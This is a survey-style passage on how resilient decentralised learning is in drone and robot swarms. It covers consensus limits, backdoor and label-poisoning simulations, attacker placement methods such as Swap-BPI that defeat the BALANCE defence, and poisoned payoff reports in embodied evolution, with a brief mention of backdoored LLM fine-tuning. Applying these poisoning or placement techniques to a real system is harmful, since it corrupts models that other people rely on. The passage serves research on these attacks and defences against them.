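Counting neighbours is a poor guide to robustness. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) points out that a network can be only 1-robust even when every member has *n*/2 neighbours. For example, suppose 100 drones are divided into two fully connected groups of 50, and each drone is linked to one partner in the other group. Each drone then has 50 neighbours, but with *F* = 1 it may discard its partner's value in every round, and the two groups may never agree.

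A designer also cannot easily check whether a large swarm is *r*-robust. Lee and Panagou note that determining *r*-robustness is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Building the property in is easier, because LeBlanc and colleagues proved that an *r*-robust network stays *r*-robust if each newcomer receives data from at least *r* existing members. For example, starting with five fully connected members and giving each newcomer three two-way links produces a 3-robust swarm of 100 with 295 links, whereas linking every pair would take 4,950.

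Flying drones do not keep such a plan for long. The topology does not have to be robust all the time, though, as long as it always becomes robust again within a limited time. In one simulation, it was guaranteed to be robust enough in only one step out of ten, and the members still agreed, but more slowly. Members can also relay values over several hops. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) shows that this reduces the connectivity W-MSR needs. Relayed values may arrive at different times, so the method has to allow for delays.

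### When a tenth of the swarm is half a neighbourhood

All these guarantees depend on the number of liars in each neighbourhood, which can be much worse than the share in the whole swarm suggests. Suppose 10 of 100 members are compromised and each honest member listens to six others chosen at random. The number of compromised neighbours then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement and which El Mrini and colleagues use in their analysis of random sampling. The probability that at least three of the six are compromised is

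$$\sum_{k=3}^{6}\frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{89}{6-k}}{\binom{99}{6}} \approx 0.0129.$$

Each honest member thus has about a 1.3% chance that at least half its neighbours are compromised, which gives an expected 90 × 0.0129, or about 1.2, of the 90 honest members in that position. The assumption behind *F* = 1 would fail for about 11% of honest members, or ten of the 90, because they would have two or more compromised neighbours.

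Even one honest member with at least half its neighbours compromised matters, because other members go on to use its value. If neighbours are redrawn at random each round, a given honest member has about a 93% chance of being in this position at least once in 200 rounds. Increasing the number of random neighbours from six to 12 reduces the expected number of honest members in this position from 1.2 to about 0.012 per round.

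An attacker who can choose the positions of compromised members, as in a radio swarm, can place them around particular victims instead of relying on chance. If all links are two-way and every member has six, ten compromised members have 60 links in total. By connecting three of these links to each victim, they could make up half the neighbours of each of 20 honest members.

### Breakdown points for gossip learning

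W-MSR handles one number at a time. Keeping several numbers jointly within the region spanned by the honest values is harder. Gaucher and colleagues cite a proof that in *d* dimensions, repeated exchanges cannot guarantee this with fewer than (*d* + 2)*F* + 1 members. Tolerating one compromised member therefore requires a group of at least six for positions in three-dimensional space, and more than a million for a model with a million parameters.

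Gaucher and colleagues therefore use a weaker requirement. They call a gossip method robust if an exchange reduces the mean squared distance between the honest members' models and the average of their starting models. The limit then depends on *b*, the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours around any honest member, and on *μ*, the algebraic connectivity of the network formed by the honest members. It no longer depends on the size of the model. Algebraic connectivity measures how hard the network is to split. It is zero if the network is already disconnected and rises as the links between any two parts become denser.

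If every link has a weight of 1, *b* is a number of neighbours. Gaucher and colleagues proved that when 2*b* ≥ *μ*, no method can guarantee robustness on every network with those values of *b* and *μ*. Their practical rule, the adaptive clipping described earlier, is robust whenever 4*b* < *μ*. Another version reaches the theoretical limit, but it requires knowing in advance which members are Byzantine.

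For *h* fully connected honest members, *μ* = *h*, so the absolute limit is again one third of the group, and the practical rule tolerates just under one fifth. Sparse networks tolerate far fewer Byzantine members. For a ring of 100 honest members, *μ* is about 0.004, far too low for a guarantee against even one Byzantine neighbour. For the two groups of 50 drones with one link each to the other side, *μ* is 2, so one Byzantine neighbour still rules out a guarantee. In the 26-member network that Gaucher and colleagues used for their digit-recognition tests, *μ* was 16. A guarantee based on that figure could cover at most seven Byzantine neighbours per honest member with any method, and the guarantee for their rule covers at most three.

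The table applies the results so far to a fully connected group of 100, the most favourable topology.

| What the honest members must achieve | Most liars tolerated | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on one sender's value, with unsigned messages | 33 | Lamport and colleagues |
| The same, with signatures | Any number | Lamport and colleagues |
| Agree on one number by W-MSR when liars tell different neighbours different things | 33 | LeBlanc and colleagues |
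| The same, when each liar tells everyone the same thing | 49 | Lee and Panagou |
| Agree on a 3D position within the region spanned by the honest ones | At most 19 | Gaucher and colleagues |
| Bring models closer to the honest average, by any rule | 33 | Gaucher and colleagues |
| The same, by the practical clipping rule | 19 | Gaucher and colleagues |

The gossip limits assume that members exchange messages in step over two-way links, that each member knows an upper limit on the Byzantine weight around it, and that the attackers may know everything and collude. The impossibility result is a worst case, showing that for the given *b* and *μ* there is some network on which every method fails. A particular network may tolerate more. The improvement is guaranteed only for a single exchange, because the attackers' small errors accumulate over many rounds.

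### Attackers who can only alter data

These limits apply when compromised members can send anything. Two results seem to disagree about how much the defender benefits when the attacker can only alter data.

The pessimistic result is a proof by Farhadkhani and colleagues that, in personalised federated learning, poisoning data is equivalent to sending false updates. In their setting, a penalty keeps each member's model close to a shared global one. Suppose, for simplicity, that each model is a single number and that nine honest members have plenty of data in which the right answer is 10. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, the global model settles at about the average of the local ones. An attacker that joins as the tenth member and wants the global model at 20 needs a local model of 110, because (9 × 10 + 110)/10 = 20. It can get one without sending a false update, by inventing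 a large dataset in which 110 is the right answer and then following the normal procedure.

This works because the theorem assumes that any participant with enough consistent data will eventually recover the model those data imply, whatever the others submit. Designers want this property for honest members with unusual data, but it applies to the attacker as well. The theorem also requires convex losses, meaning error functions with no local minimum worse than the best one, a constant learning rate and false updates that converge over time. Under these conditions, one attacker can steer the global model to a chosen target by sending false updates if and only if it can get arbitrarily close to that target with false data.

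Despite this equivalence, Farhadkhani and colleagues found that a penalty based on the distance itself, instead of its square, prevented arbitrary manipulation because it limits each member's pull on the global model. With this penalty, the global model in the example would behave like a median and stay near 10. Their proof covers systems with a server, but they suggest that the setting could extend to serverless learning. Most neural networks do not have convex losses, so applying the result to a swarm of drones that train such networks is an extrapolation.

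Boudou and colleagues derived bounds showing that Byzantine and data-poisoning attackers differ in how much they can harm a model's performance on new data, but they accept that both can do similar harm to its fit to the training data. They also had no strong lower bound on Byzantine harm when fewer than a third of the members misbehave, so their theory doesn't establish how large the difference is for a swarm with one compromised member in ten.

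The optimistic result comes from *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (January 2026), which considers members that train on falsely labelled examples but otherwise follow the protocol. When honest data differ widely between members, the error remaining under plain weighted averaging grows with the square of the poisoned share of the whole network. Under the best robust aggregation rules of a common type, it grows with the square of the largest poisoned share in any honest member's neighbourhood. In the random swarm of 100, a tenth of the whole network is poisoned, but the largest share in a neighbourhood can easily be three or four times that.

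Averaging has an advantage over robust rules because it treats all members alike. A robust rule cannot distinguish a poisoned neighbour from an honest one whose data is unusual because it was collected elsewhere, so it may discard useful information. In the proof, the averaging weights add up to 1 both for what each member receives and for what it sends, so over many rounds no member gains more influence than another. A falsely labelled dataset therefore keeps its small global share of influence, even in a vulnerable spot in the swarm.

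The experiments used ten members, one of which reversed its digit labels, turning 0 into 9, 1 into 8 and so on. When each member held different classes of images, averaging was among the best methods on a well-connected network and the best on two sparse ones. When all members held similar data, averaging lost this advantage, and some robust rules did better on one of the sparse networks. The test was small, but the results fit the theory.

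The optimistic proof assumes that poisoned data can push a member's update away from the honest average only about as far as honest members normally differ from each other. False labels on real images satisfy this assumption for some standard models. The invented dataset in the equivalence proof need not satisfy it, because the attacker chooses the inputs as well as the labels and can make the implied model as extreme as necessary. The two results are compatible because they describe attackers with different powers. A defender who has seen only flipped labels cannot rule out an attacker who also chooses the inputs.

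Choosing plain averaging because of the 2026 result therefore assumes that every member still runs its proper software. If that assumption is wrong, one Byzantine member that can see its neighbours' messages can use the state-override attack to replace their models with its own.

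## Simulations of swarms that train a shared model

Many simulated attacks on gossip learning try to plant a backdoor. An accuracy check quickly exposes an attack that ruins the shared model, but a backdoored model works normally until the trigger appears. The theoretical limits describe the worst case, while simulations show how far a backdoor spreads in particular networks and how much that depends on which members the attacker controls.

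### How a backdoor reaches members that never saw the false data

In the kind of gossip learning studied by Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning*, each member periodically sends its model to a neighbour. The neighbour merges the received parameters with its own, trains the result on its local data and keeps it as its new model. Later it sends this model to one of its own neighbours. ("Swarm learning" usually means something else. As Shammar, Cui and Al-qaness (2025), in *Swarm Learning*, explain, it is a framework in which organisations such as hospitals train together and a blockchain picks a temporary leader to merge their models.)

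In Pham and colleagues' simulation, the swarm's members learned to recognise handwritten digits. A malicious member stamped a small pattern, the trigger, on some of its images, relabelled them as 0 and trained on them. It otherwise followed the rules.

The model gives every pixel a weight for every digit, adds up the weights of the inked pixels and picks the digit with the highest total. Training on the stamped images raises the weights linking the trigger's pixels to the digit 0. Suppose one of these weights is 8 in the malicious member's model and 0 in everyone else's. The first neighbour averages the two models and gets 4. It passes its model on to the next member, which does the same and gets 2. That member has never exchanged anything with the malicious member, but its model is now more likely to pick 0 when the pattern appears.

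Training on honest images may not undo this. In such a model, an image changes a pixel's weights only if that pixel has ink in it. If the trigger sits in a corner where ordinary digits never have ink, honest images don't change its pixels' weights, and only averaging with clean models can shrink them.

*Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026), which proposes active audits of suspicious neighbours, models a backdoor as an infection. Averaging dilutes it, and each round of honest training multiplies its strength by 1 − λ, where λ is a decay rate between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.1, a backdoor that is not renewed would keep 35% of its strength after ten rounds. Larger neural networks forget more easily. Attackers do renew backdoors, so in this model a backdoor's strength builds up over time but falls off geometrically with distance from the source.

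Blocking most of the poisoned updates does not stop the backdoor from building up. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) describes a simulation of 16 members with three neighbours each, one of them malicious, learning to classify small colour photographs. The backdoor still worked on 55% of triggered images on average when honest members rejected half of the malicious updates, and on 34% when they rejected three quarters.

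### An early test with up to 150 members

Pham and colleagues simulated groups of 100 and 150 members, with up to 30% of them malicious. Each member had 250 images, about 25 of each digit. The malicious members added a nine-pixel trigger to 50 of their images (20%). Pham and colleagues call them Byzantine, although these members altered only their data. The researchers averaged at least ten runs for each setting. They measured the honest members' accuracy on normal images and how often those members classified triggered images of other digits as 0.

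They tried five topologies. In one, each member could send to 20 others. In another, every member had exactly 20 two-way links. The others were a purely random network, a "small-world" network that combines local links with long shortcuts, and a network whose link counts followed Zipf's law, so a few hubs had very many links and most members had few.

With 30% of members malicious and placed at random, honest members classified between 10% and 20% of triggered images as 0 in the first four topologies. This was 10 to 20 times the rate without an attack, which implies a baseline of about 1%. The backdoor therefore had an effect, but it failed on at least 80% of triggered images. It was least effective in the small-world network and most effective in the network in which each member sent to 20 others.

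These figures apply when members split their models into many parts, which the algorithm sends one at a time to save bandwidth. The backdoor was much stronger when members sent whole models, and sometimes when they used only four parts. Accuracy on normal images also fell in these cases, which could have revealed the attack.

Splitting the model may help because it spreads the trigger across several messages. A model that maps 784 pixels to ten digits has 7,850 parameters, and only 90 of them connect the nine trigger pixels to the digits. A message with the whole model delivers all 90 at once. If members split the model into eight random parts, a message delivers about 11 of them, and the receiver may merge several clean parts before the rest arrive. Pham and colleagues give this kind of dilution as the explanation, but it cannot be the full explanation, because splitting slows down clean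 parameters just as much. They add that a member may react to a message by immediately sending one of its own, which lets a poisoned whole model spread quickly through a network where everyone is online. The protection also depends on attackers following the algorithm, since a Byzantine member could keep sending the parts that contain the trigger.

Placing the attackers at hubs made a large difference only where the network had real hubs. In the Zipf network of 150 members, moving 45 attackers from random positions to the best-connected ones raised the backdoor's success rate by 48 percentage points on average, because the hubs are the main or only neighbours of many other members. The same move added one point in the small-world network, where members all have similar numbers of links and the best-connected 45 are hardly better placed than the others. In the Zipf network, placing attackers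 at hubs also reduced accuracy on normal images by 38 points more than random placement did, so the attack was no longer hidden.

Pham and colleagues then simulated dropouts by giving each member a 20% chance of being online in any round. Training took longer, but the results ended up close to those of the always-online group, except in the whole-model setting, where the attack became weaker. In a Zipf network with dropouts, five attackers had almost no effect even at the hubs, and 40 randomly placed attackers did slightly more harm than 20 at the hubs.

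This test probably overstates how well the defence works, because the attackers were offline as often as everyone else. A given pair of honest members is online together in 4% of rounds (0.2 × 0.2). An attacker that never disconnected would find a given neighbour online in 20% of rounds, so its messages could get through five times as often as an honest member's. Pham and colleagues planned to study that case later.

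### Three attackers who amplify their updates

Far fewer attackers can succeed if they also tamper with the model updates they send. In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) simulated 60 members with three attackers, who put a trigger on half of their images and multiplied their updates by ten. After 200 rounds, honest models were at least 95% accurate on normal digits but misclassified 99% of triggered ones. Pham and colleagues' data poisoners made up 30% of the group, but their attack success rate was only 10–20% when they were placed randomly in the first four topologies and members split their models into many parts. They did much better at the hubs of the Zipf network or when members sent whole models. Multiplying the updates is probably one reason for the gap, but the two studies also trained different models, and Syros and colleagues'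 members sent complete updates.

Syros and colleagues were also among the first to study attackers who choose their positions in the network. They compared random placement with placement based on several measures of how well connected a member is. When the honest members' models had reached 90–93% accuracy, attackers in central positions were generally about twice as successful as randomly placed ones. By 97% accuracy, the attack worked almost perfectly from any position, so central positions had helped it succeed sooner. Attackers who could see only 20% of the network still reached 98% success.

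Syros and colleagues concluded that networks with hubs are the most vulnerable. But their comparison does not isolate the effect of hubs, because members of their hub network had 19 neighbours on average, compared with 12 in the small-world network and 5.5 in the random one.

Dropping the highest and lowest value of each parameter did not stop the backdoor, but it failed when each member limited the size of its neighbours' updates to a tenth of the limit for its own. With six attackers, this limit cut the backdoor's success to zero and left accuracy at 96%. These attackers did not use the state-override attack, which defeated a different clipping rule by taking many small steps.

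### What makes a position dangerous

Well-connected members are often linked to each other, so attackers who capture several of them may keep influencing the same neighbours. MaxSpAN-FL, the method in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025), spreads attackers out to avoid this. It draws a region of nearby members around every possible position. With 25 members and five attackers, each region holds about five members. The method picks the first attacker at random, then repeatedly adds the member whose region overlaps least with the regions of those already chosen. A second version then lets each attacker "hop" to a more central neighbour, depending on the shape of the network.

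They compared both versions with random placement and with choosing the members that had the highest eigenvector centrality, a score that is high when a member's neighbours also score highly. The members learned to recognise items of clothing in small images. Attackers altered their own images in the direction that most increased the model's error, aiming to reduce overall accuracy rather than plant a backdoor.

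In 25-member networks that linked nearby members, as short-range radios would, spreading attackers out lowered honest members' accuracy to 19.9% with the hopping version and 20.6% with the basic version. Random placement lowered it to 21.4%, and placement by eigenvector centrality to only 34.3%. Spreading attackers out did only slightly more damage in the end than random placement, but did it sooner. In networks with hubs, placement by eigenvector centrality did the most damage, lowering accuracy to 19.3%, compared with 20.4% for hopping and 21.1% for random placement.

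Piaseczny and colleagues also report an advantage of 679% for one 25-member network with two attackers. This figure compares the accuracy lost over the whole run with the loss under the next-best placement, so it can be very large when the next-best placement causes almost no loss. The final accuracies are a better guide to how much placement matters.

Gabrielli and Tolomei replaced such rules of thumb with a direct calculation. As before, $W_{ij}$ is the weight that member *i* gives to member *j*. Multiplying the table of weights $W$ by itself *t* times gives $(W^t)_{ik}$, the share of *k*'s message that has reached *i* after *t* rounds by every possible route. Their score, Byzantine Placement Influence or BPI, adds up these shares over *T* rounds for a set of attackers $B$ and averages them over the honest members $H$:

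$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i\in H}\sum_{k\in B}(W^t)_{ik}.$$

In a ring of 12 where every member gives a third of the weight to itself and a third to each neighbour, every position has two links and the same centrality by any measure. If two attackers sit side by side, each has only one honest neighbour and part of its influence goes to the other attacker, so the score after two rounds is about 0.16. If they sit on opposite sides of the ring, it is about 0.27.

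The number of possible sets of members soon becomes too large for an attacker to score them all. Greedy-BPI instead adds attackers one at a time, choosing the most useful each time. Swap-BPI then exchanges attackers for honest members until no single exchange raises the score. Neither method has to train a model.

Gabrielli and Tolomei tested these methods with 50 members, five of them malicious, over 30 rounds of digit recognition. The attackers put a small white square on 20% of their images and relabelled them as 0. All six topologies averaged about four or five links per member, which avoids the problem in Syros and colleagues' comparison. The table shows the percentage of triggered images that honest members classified as 0.

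| Topology | Random | Most links | MaxSpAN-FL | Swap-BPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of tight groups | 38.6 | 37.0 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Tight groups with more cross-links | 41.4 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
| Hubs (scale-free) | 19.7 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 59.5 |
| Communities with uneven numbers of links | 27.2 | 56.0 | 29.7 | 64.7 |
| Dense core, sparse edge | 17.0 | 50.4 | 31.9 | 60.6 |
| Links between nearby members | 32.3 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 48.9 |

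Each figure is an average of only five runs, so differences of a few points mean little, but the broad pattern is clear. Choosing the members with the most links works well in networks with hubs and no better than chance elsewhere. Spreading attackers out works in networks made of similar groups but fails to exploit hubs where they exist. Swap-BPI did well everywhere because its calculation accounts for both the number of links and the spread of attackers.

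The network in the last row most resembles a radio swarm. The two other centrality measures that Gabrielli and Tolomei tried did much worse there than random placement, at 19.6% and 14.7%. In a flat network like this, the most central members tend to be clustered in one area. An attacker poisoning a drone swarm would probably do better with a few drones in separate parts of the formation than with several in its densest part.

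Position mattered less for a cruder attack that added a large fixed error to every malicious model. Averaged over the six topologies, this attack lowered honest members' accuracy by about 16 percentage points when the attackers held random positions and 21 when they held the Swap-BPI positions. For the backdoor, the averages were 29% and 54%. A backdoor is a weaker signal that fades as it travels, so it benefits more from a short route.

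A good position mainly helps an attacker spread its backdoor sooner. In Gabrielli and Tolomei's setup, the weights on what each member receives add up to 1, as do the weights on what it sends, so all members have equal influence in the long run. If nothing wore the backdoor away, position would eventually stop mattering, which fits Syros and colleagues' finding that randomly placed attackers eventually caught up. But when honest training wears the backdoor away, members far from the attacker may never receive enough of it.

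The attackers' positions can also make a defence look better than it is. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* proposes BALANCE, in which a member accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to the member's own, with a limit that tightens during training. Gabrielli and Tolomei rebuilt two of the networks from its evaluation, with 20 members and four attackers. With the attackers in their original positions, the backdoor worked on 39.2% of triggered images in a random network and 16.0% in a ring. Using Swap-BPI to position the attackers raised these figures to 99.8% and 82.4%. BALANCE sometimes did worse than plain averaging. A poisoned model trained mostly on ordinary images can stay close enough to be accepted, and it may then have more influence because the filter has removed other models.

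These results assume that the attacker knows the whole network and can capture any member, and that links never change. Fixed links are the least realistic of these assumptions for a swarm. Piaseczny and colleagues partly tested this assumption by removing some members and links after the attacker had chosen its positions. In the radio-like networks, their placement methods still did the most damage, but honest members' accuracy under the hopping version rose from 21.9% with few failures to 27.6% with many. In sparse networks with hubs, random placement did the most damage in all but the mildest setting.

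### The same poison with and without a server

An attacker's position makes no difference when members send their updates to a server. The question is whether a well-placed attacker does more harm in a gossip network than it would with a server.

The BPI formula gives a partial answer. Gabrielli and Tolomei used Metropolis weights, which give the link between two members a weight of 1/(1 + n), where n is the larger of their neighbour counts. With these weights, no member can pass on a total weight of more than 1 per round, so five attackers among 50 members can score at most 30 × 5/45 ≈ 3.33 over 30 rounds. A server that weights all members equally gives them a score of 3.0 from any position, so the best position in a gossip network adds at most 11% to the attackers' average exposure.

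This protection disappears if members take a simple average of everything they receive. Suppose a malicious hub is the only neighbour of 20 members. Under a simple average, each member gives the hub half the weight, a total of 10. Under Metropolis weights, each gives it 1/21, a total of 0.95. The cap does not help against attackers who amplify their updates, but they can also do that when a server combines the updates.

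Of the simulations, the one by Sabella and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing swarms with and without a server. As described earlier, they gave the same corrupted digits to 50 members in both settings, and the server's advantage was small. Their gossip network was sparse, with strong hubs, and they put the corrupted images on the best-connected members. Even so, concentrating all the corrupted images on the main hub did far less damage than spreading them over 45 members. A hub that trains normally on bad images still contributes only one model to each neighbour's average.

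They also found that members with at least one neighbour whose data were clean did better than the network as a whole. Overall accuracy fell by at most ten percentage points, because the corruption affected mainly two digits. None of these experiments included a backdoor. Testing a backdoor with and without a server, using the same attackers, data and number of rounds, would be more informative than another comparison of topologies.

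### Simulated drones and vehicles

Studies presented as drone-swarm research often involve no flight. *TASER* (Huang and Yang, 2026) presents a backdoor defence for drones that train without a server. Each drone treats its model update as a signal and splits it into frequencies. It keeps only the frequencies that matter most for the normal task and requests only those from its neighbours. Huang and Yang observed that attackers who disguise their updates as normal ones tend to concentrate the backdoor in a narrow middle band, which this selection mostly discards. On colour photographs, keeping 10% of the frequencies reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 15% and lowered accuracy by up to five percentage points. Keeping only 5% badly damaged the model.

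The tests used standard sets of handwritten characters and small photographs, with 200 simulated members and ten chosen at random to take part in each round. This arrangement suits a server better than short-range radios. The results are evidence about a way of filtering updates but provide little evidence about drones, and the attacks were not designed to evade this filter.

*Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (2026) studies drones that use a server, and attackers who force a drone offline and then impersonate it. The attack is not data poisoning, but it reveals a weakness that poisoners could also exploit. When one drone held most of the examples of a class, losing that drone disproportionately harmed the model's performance on that class. In image tests that give every member a similar mix of pictures, no member holds most of the examples of a class.

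Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, simulated something closer to a moving swarm, with 100 vehicles whose links changed as they drove. The 94 vehicles that had data learned to tell normal safety messages, which report details such as position and speed, from a malicious flood of messages. Exchanging models with vehicles in range raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 80.0%.

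The attack reversed labels on some vehicles, so that malicious messages were labelled normal and normal ones malicious. When Demir and colleagues reversed all labels on the 25 vehicles that had learned best on their own, average accuracy fell to 73.8%, still better than when vehicles learned from clean data without any exchange. With 47 poisoned vehicles it fell to 66.2%, and with 70 to 53.1%, close to guessing. Reversing only a quarter of the labels did little harm, and accuracy was still 75.4% with 70 poisoned vehicles.

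Position mattered here too. Poisoning the 25 vehicles that belonged to the largest connected groups over time reduced accuracy to 70.1%, a bigger loss than poisoning the 25 best learners. An attacker could estimate group sizes by listening to radio traffic, but would have trouble finding out which vehicles learn best. Demir and colleagues conclude that false labels spread over several hops. However, their averages include the poisoned vehicles, so they do not show how much of the loss fell on honest ones.

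### What image benchmarks leave out

Image benchmarks let researchers change one thing at a time. If 50 members get the same images in every run and only the attackers' positions change, the positions must have caused any difference in the results. The digits are also easy to learn, so hundreds of runs are practical. Such tests are therefore good evidence that backdoors can cross several hops, or that one defence's effectiveness depends on where the attackers are, but the percentages do not carry over to other tasks.

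Researchers have begun to use other tasks. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies language models that members adapt together without a server. The trigger makes a model refuse a request. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) simulates ten agents that must spread out over a set of landmarks. Two of the agents send false parameters. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) applies joint training to robots.

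A fixed network with randomly distributed images cannot capture some effects of movement. The most important is that a drone's position determines both its neighbours and its data. Drones that fly together photograph the same ground, so a deceptive object there can poison a whole neighbourhood, whose members will then reinforce one another's errors. In most of the simulations, by contrast, a poisoned member's neighbours hold an independent sample of clean images that helps to correct the error.

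Changing neighbours could help either attackers or defenders. *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) reviews evidence that picking random neighbours in each round makes models converge faster. Faster mixing spreads a backdoor further but also dilutes it sooner, and it removes the advantage an attacker gains from a carefully chosen position. However, drones do not meet at random, and a malicious drone could fly from group to group and poison each in turn, which an attacker in a fixed network cannot do. Defences also have to handle unfamiliar neighbours. The defence for language models, for instance, requires each member to know who its neighbours' neighbours are and every neighbourhood to have an honest majority. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) notes that checks on models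 usually start only after a newcomer has joined the neighbourhood.

Finally, a backdoor's success rate is measured on single still images, while a drone sees an object in many frames before it acts. If the backdoor caused an error in each frame with an independent probability of 20%, a majority vote over nine frames would be wrong only about 2% of the time. But a trigger painted on the object appears in every frame, so the drone may make the same mistake in all nine.

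## Simulations of swarms that evolve their strategies

In gossip learning, members average what they receive, whereas in an evolutionary swarm they copy the strategies, or behaviour rules, that seem to work well. An attacker can therefore spread a bad strategy by making it look slightly better than the good one, without having to outweigh the honest members' data.

### Copying what pays

The standard description of this process is the replicator equation, which *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) traces to work by Taylor and Jonker in 1978. A strategy's share of the population grows at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Suppose there are two strategies, A and B, and a share *x* of the members use A. The average payoff is then $x\pi_A + (1-x)\pi_B$, so A beats the average by $(1-x)(\pi_A - \pi_B)$, which gives

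$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(\pi_A - \pi_B).$$

The factor $x(1-x)$ is largest when the two strategies are equally common. It is zero when all agents use the same strategy, because there is no other strategy to copy.

Suppose half of a swarm's drones search a field in straight lines (A), which has a payoff of 3, and half search in spirals (B), which has a payoff of 2. Then *dx*/*dt* = 0.5 × 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.25, and A spreads. If false data lowers A's apparent payoff to 1.5, the rate becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.5 − 2) = −0.125, and B spreads even though A still works better. Lowering A's apparent payoff by any amount greater than the true gap of 1 would have the same effect, so an attacker needs less distortion when two strategies perform almost equally well.

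If both payoffs stay constant, A reaches 99% of the swarm after five units of time without the attack and falls to 8% with it. Once the false data stops, A takes another 2.5 units to return to 50%. In a swarm of ten, 8% is less than one drone, and copying cannot bring back a strategy that no drone uses. Evolutionary swarms usually add small random changes, or mutations, to keep some variety.

The damage can also outlast the attack when a strategy's payoff depends on how many others use it. *On Adaptive-Gain Control of Replicator Dynamics in Population Games* (2023) includes the simplest case, a coordination game in which two members each get a payoff of 1 if their strategies match and 0 otherwise. If a share $x$ of the swarm uses strategy A and the rest use B, A's average payoff exceeds B's by $x - (1-x) = 2x - 1$, so A takes over if it starts above one half and dies out if it starts below.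 For example, if 60% of drones pass oncoming drones on the right and the rest pass on the left, the true payoffs will soon lead all of them to pass on the right. If false data pushes that share down to 45%, the true payoffs will lead all of them to pass on the left, even after the false data stops. The swarm in this example has no trained model to poison, but its current mix of strategies retains the effect of the false data.

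### Robots that evolve while they work

In embodied evolution, robots run this kind of process themselves after deployment. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2017) dates the term to 1999. Each robot carries a genome, a set of control parameters that determines how it behaves. It uses the genome for a while and scores its own performance, for example by counting collected items or collisions. When it meets another robot, it sends its genome, sometimes with the score, and stores the one it receives. Eventually it selects one or more stored genomes without direction from a central authority, mutates or recombines them, and switches to the result.

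*Morphological computation and decentralized learning in a swarm of sterically interacting robots* (Ben Zion, Fersula and colleagues, 2021) shows that the method works on real hardware. Up to 64 small robots searched for a lit area too small to hold them all, and learned to search better by exchanging information when they met.

False data can enter such a swarm in three ways.

An attacker can also poison the measurements from which robots calculate their payoffs. If robots score themselves by the light they measure, anyone who shines a second lamp on the arena changes the scores. Signing the messages would not help, because the robots compute and report these scores correctly, and every robot under the lamp makes the same error. *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2024) analyses a subtler version, in which players learn about their payoffs by making small trial changes to their actions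 and observing the result. A deceptive player with private information about the others' trial pattern can vary its own actions to match. The others then mistake its effect on their payoffs for the effect of their own changes, and adapt as if they were playing a different game.

**Poisoned payoff reports.** A Byzantine robot can attach a false score to its genome. How far that score travels depends on a design detail in the model of Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*. When robots *i* and *n* meet, *i* teaches *n* its strategy with probability

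$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \tanh[\alpha(R_i - R_n)]\bigr),$$

where $R$ is a robot's score and α sets how strongly the difference counts. Otherwise *n* teaches *i*. Suppose α = 1, honest robots score 2, and the attacker's strategy is really worth 1. With its true score, the attacker would become the teacher in 12% of meetings. If it claims a score of 4, it does so in 98%.

In this model the student copies the teacher's memory of past results as well as its strategy, and computes its score from that memory. Jung and colleagues chose this rule because learning is more efficient when the student's score matches its new strategy immediately. The student also inherits the false 4, however, and can use it to convert the next robot without misreporting its own score. The student's memory then drifts towards the true value of 1. If the score is the remembered value, it drops below the honest robots'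 2 after about 1.1 times the memory's averaging period, so the attacker would have to keep renewing the false value. If students kept their own memories instead, a new convert would start with its old score of 2 and have no advantage over its neighbours.

**Poisoned strategies.** A robot can also pass on a harmful genome with its true score if the strategy benefits the robot that uses it but harms the group. Bredeche and colleagues note that in all the task-based research they reviewed, each robot scored its own performance independently of the others. A genome that made robots collect items quickly by blocking other robots' paths would therefore earn a high score and spread. Genomes also spread when robots meet, so one that made robots seek out more meetings could become more common without being any better at the task.

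No published study appears to have tested any of these attacks on embodied evolution. Bredeche and colleagues' research agenda covers benchmarks, how to share credit within a group, and the risk that robots adapt in ways their users do not want, but it does not mention attackers. The three attacks are therefore deductions from how the algorithms work, and nobody has measured how many robots sending false data they would require.

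### Evidence from evolutionary computing

The nearest results concern computers that work together to search for good solutions. *Cheating-Tolerance of Parallel and Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms in Desktop Grids* (Muszynski, 2015) analyses evolutionary searches that run on volunteers' machines, some of which return false results. Its proofs show that the selection mechanism largely determines whether the search still finds valid solutions. In a gossip-based version, cheaters could affect the search only by tampering with the connections between machines, but very few cheaters could split the network.

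Anyone can check a score in these searches, which is an advantage over robots in the field. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) built a defence on this property in *Byzantine-Resilient Learning Beyond Gradients*. In their type of search, workers try random changes to a model, and the whole group adopts the best one. A worker that reports a single false score could therefore get its change adopted by everyone in one step. Under the defence, each worker broadcasts its claimed score along with the short random seed that generated its change. Any other worker can then recreate the change, run the model once and reject a false claim.

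This check requires every worker to hold the same training data and compute identical scores. Robots rarely meet either condition, because each tests its genome in a different place and at a different time. A genome that scored 4 on open ground may score 1 among obstacles without anyone falsifying either score. A robot can still test a received genome before passing it on, and researchers have proposed re-testing promising genomes to reduce the effect of luck. Such a test would expose many false reports, but the robot would have to run the bad strategy for a while. It would not expose poisoned inputs if the second test took place under the same false lamp.

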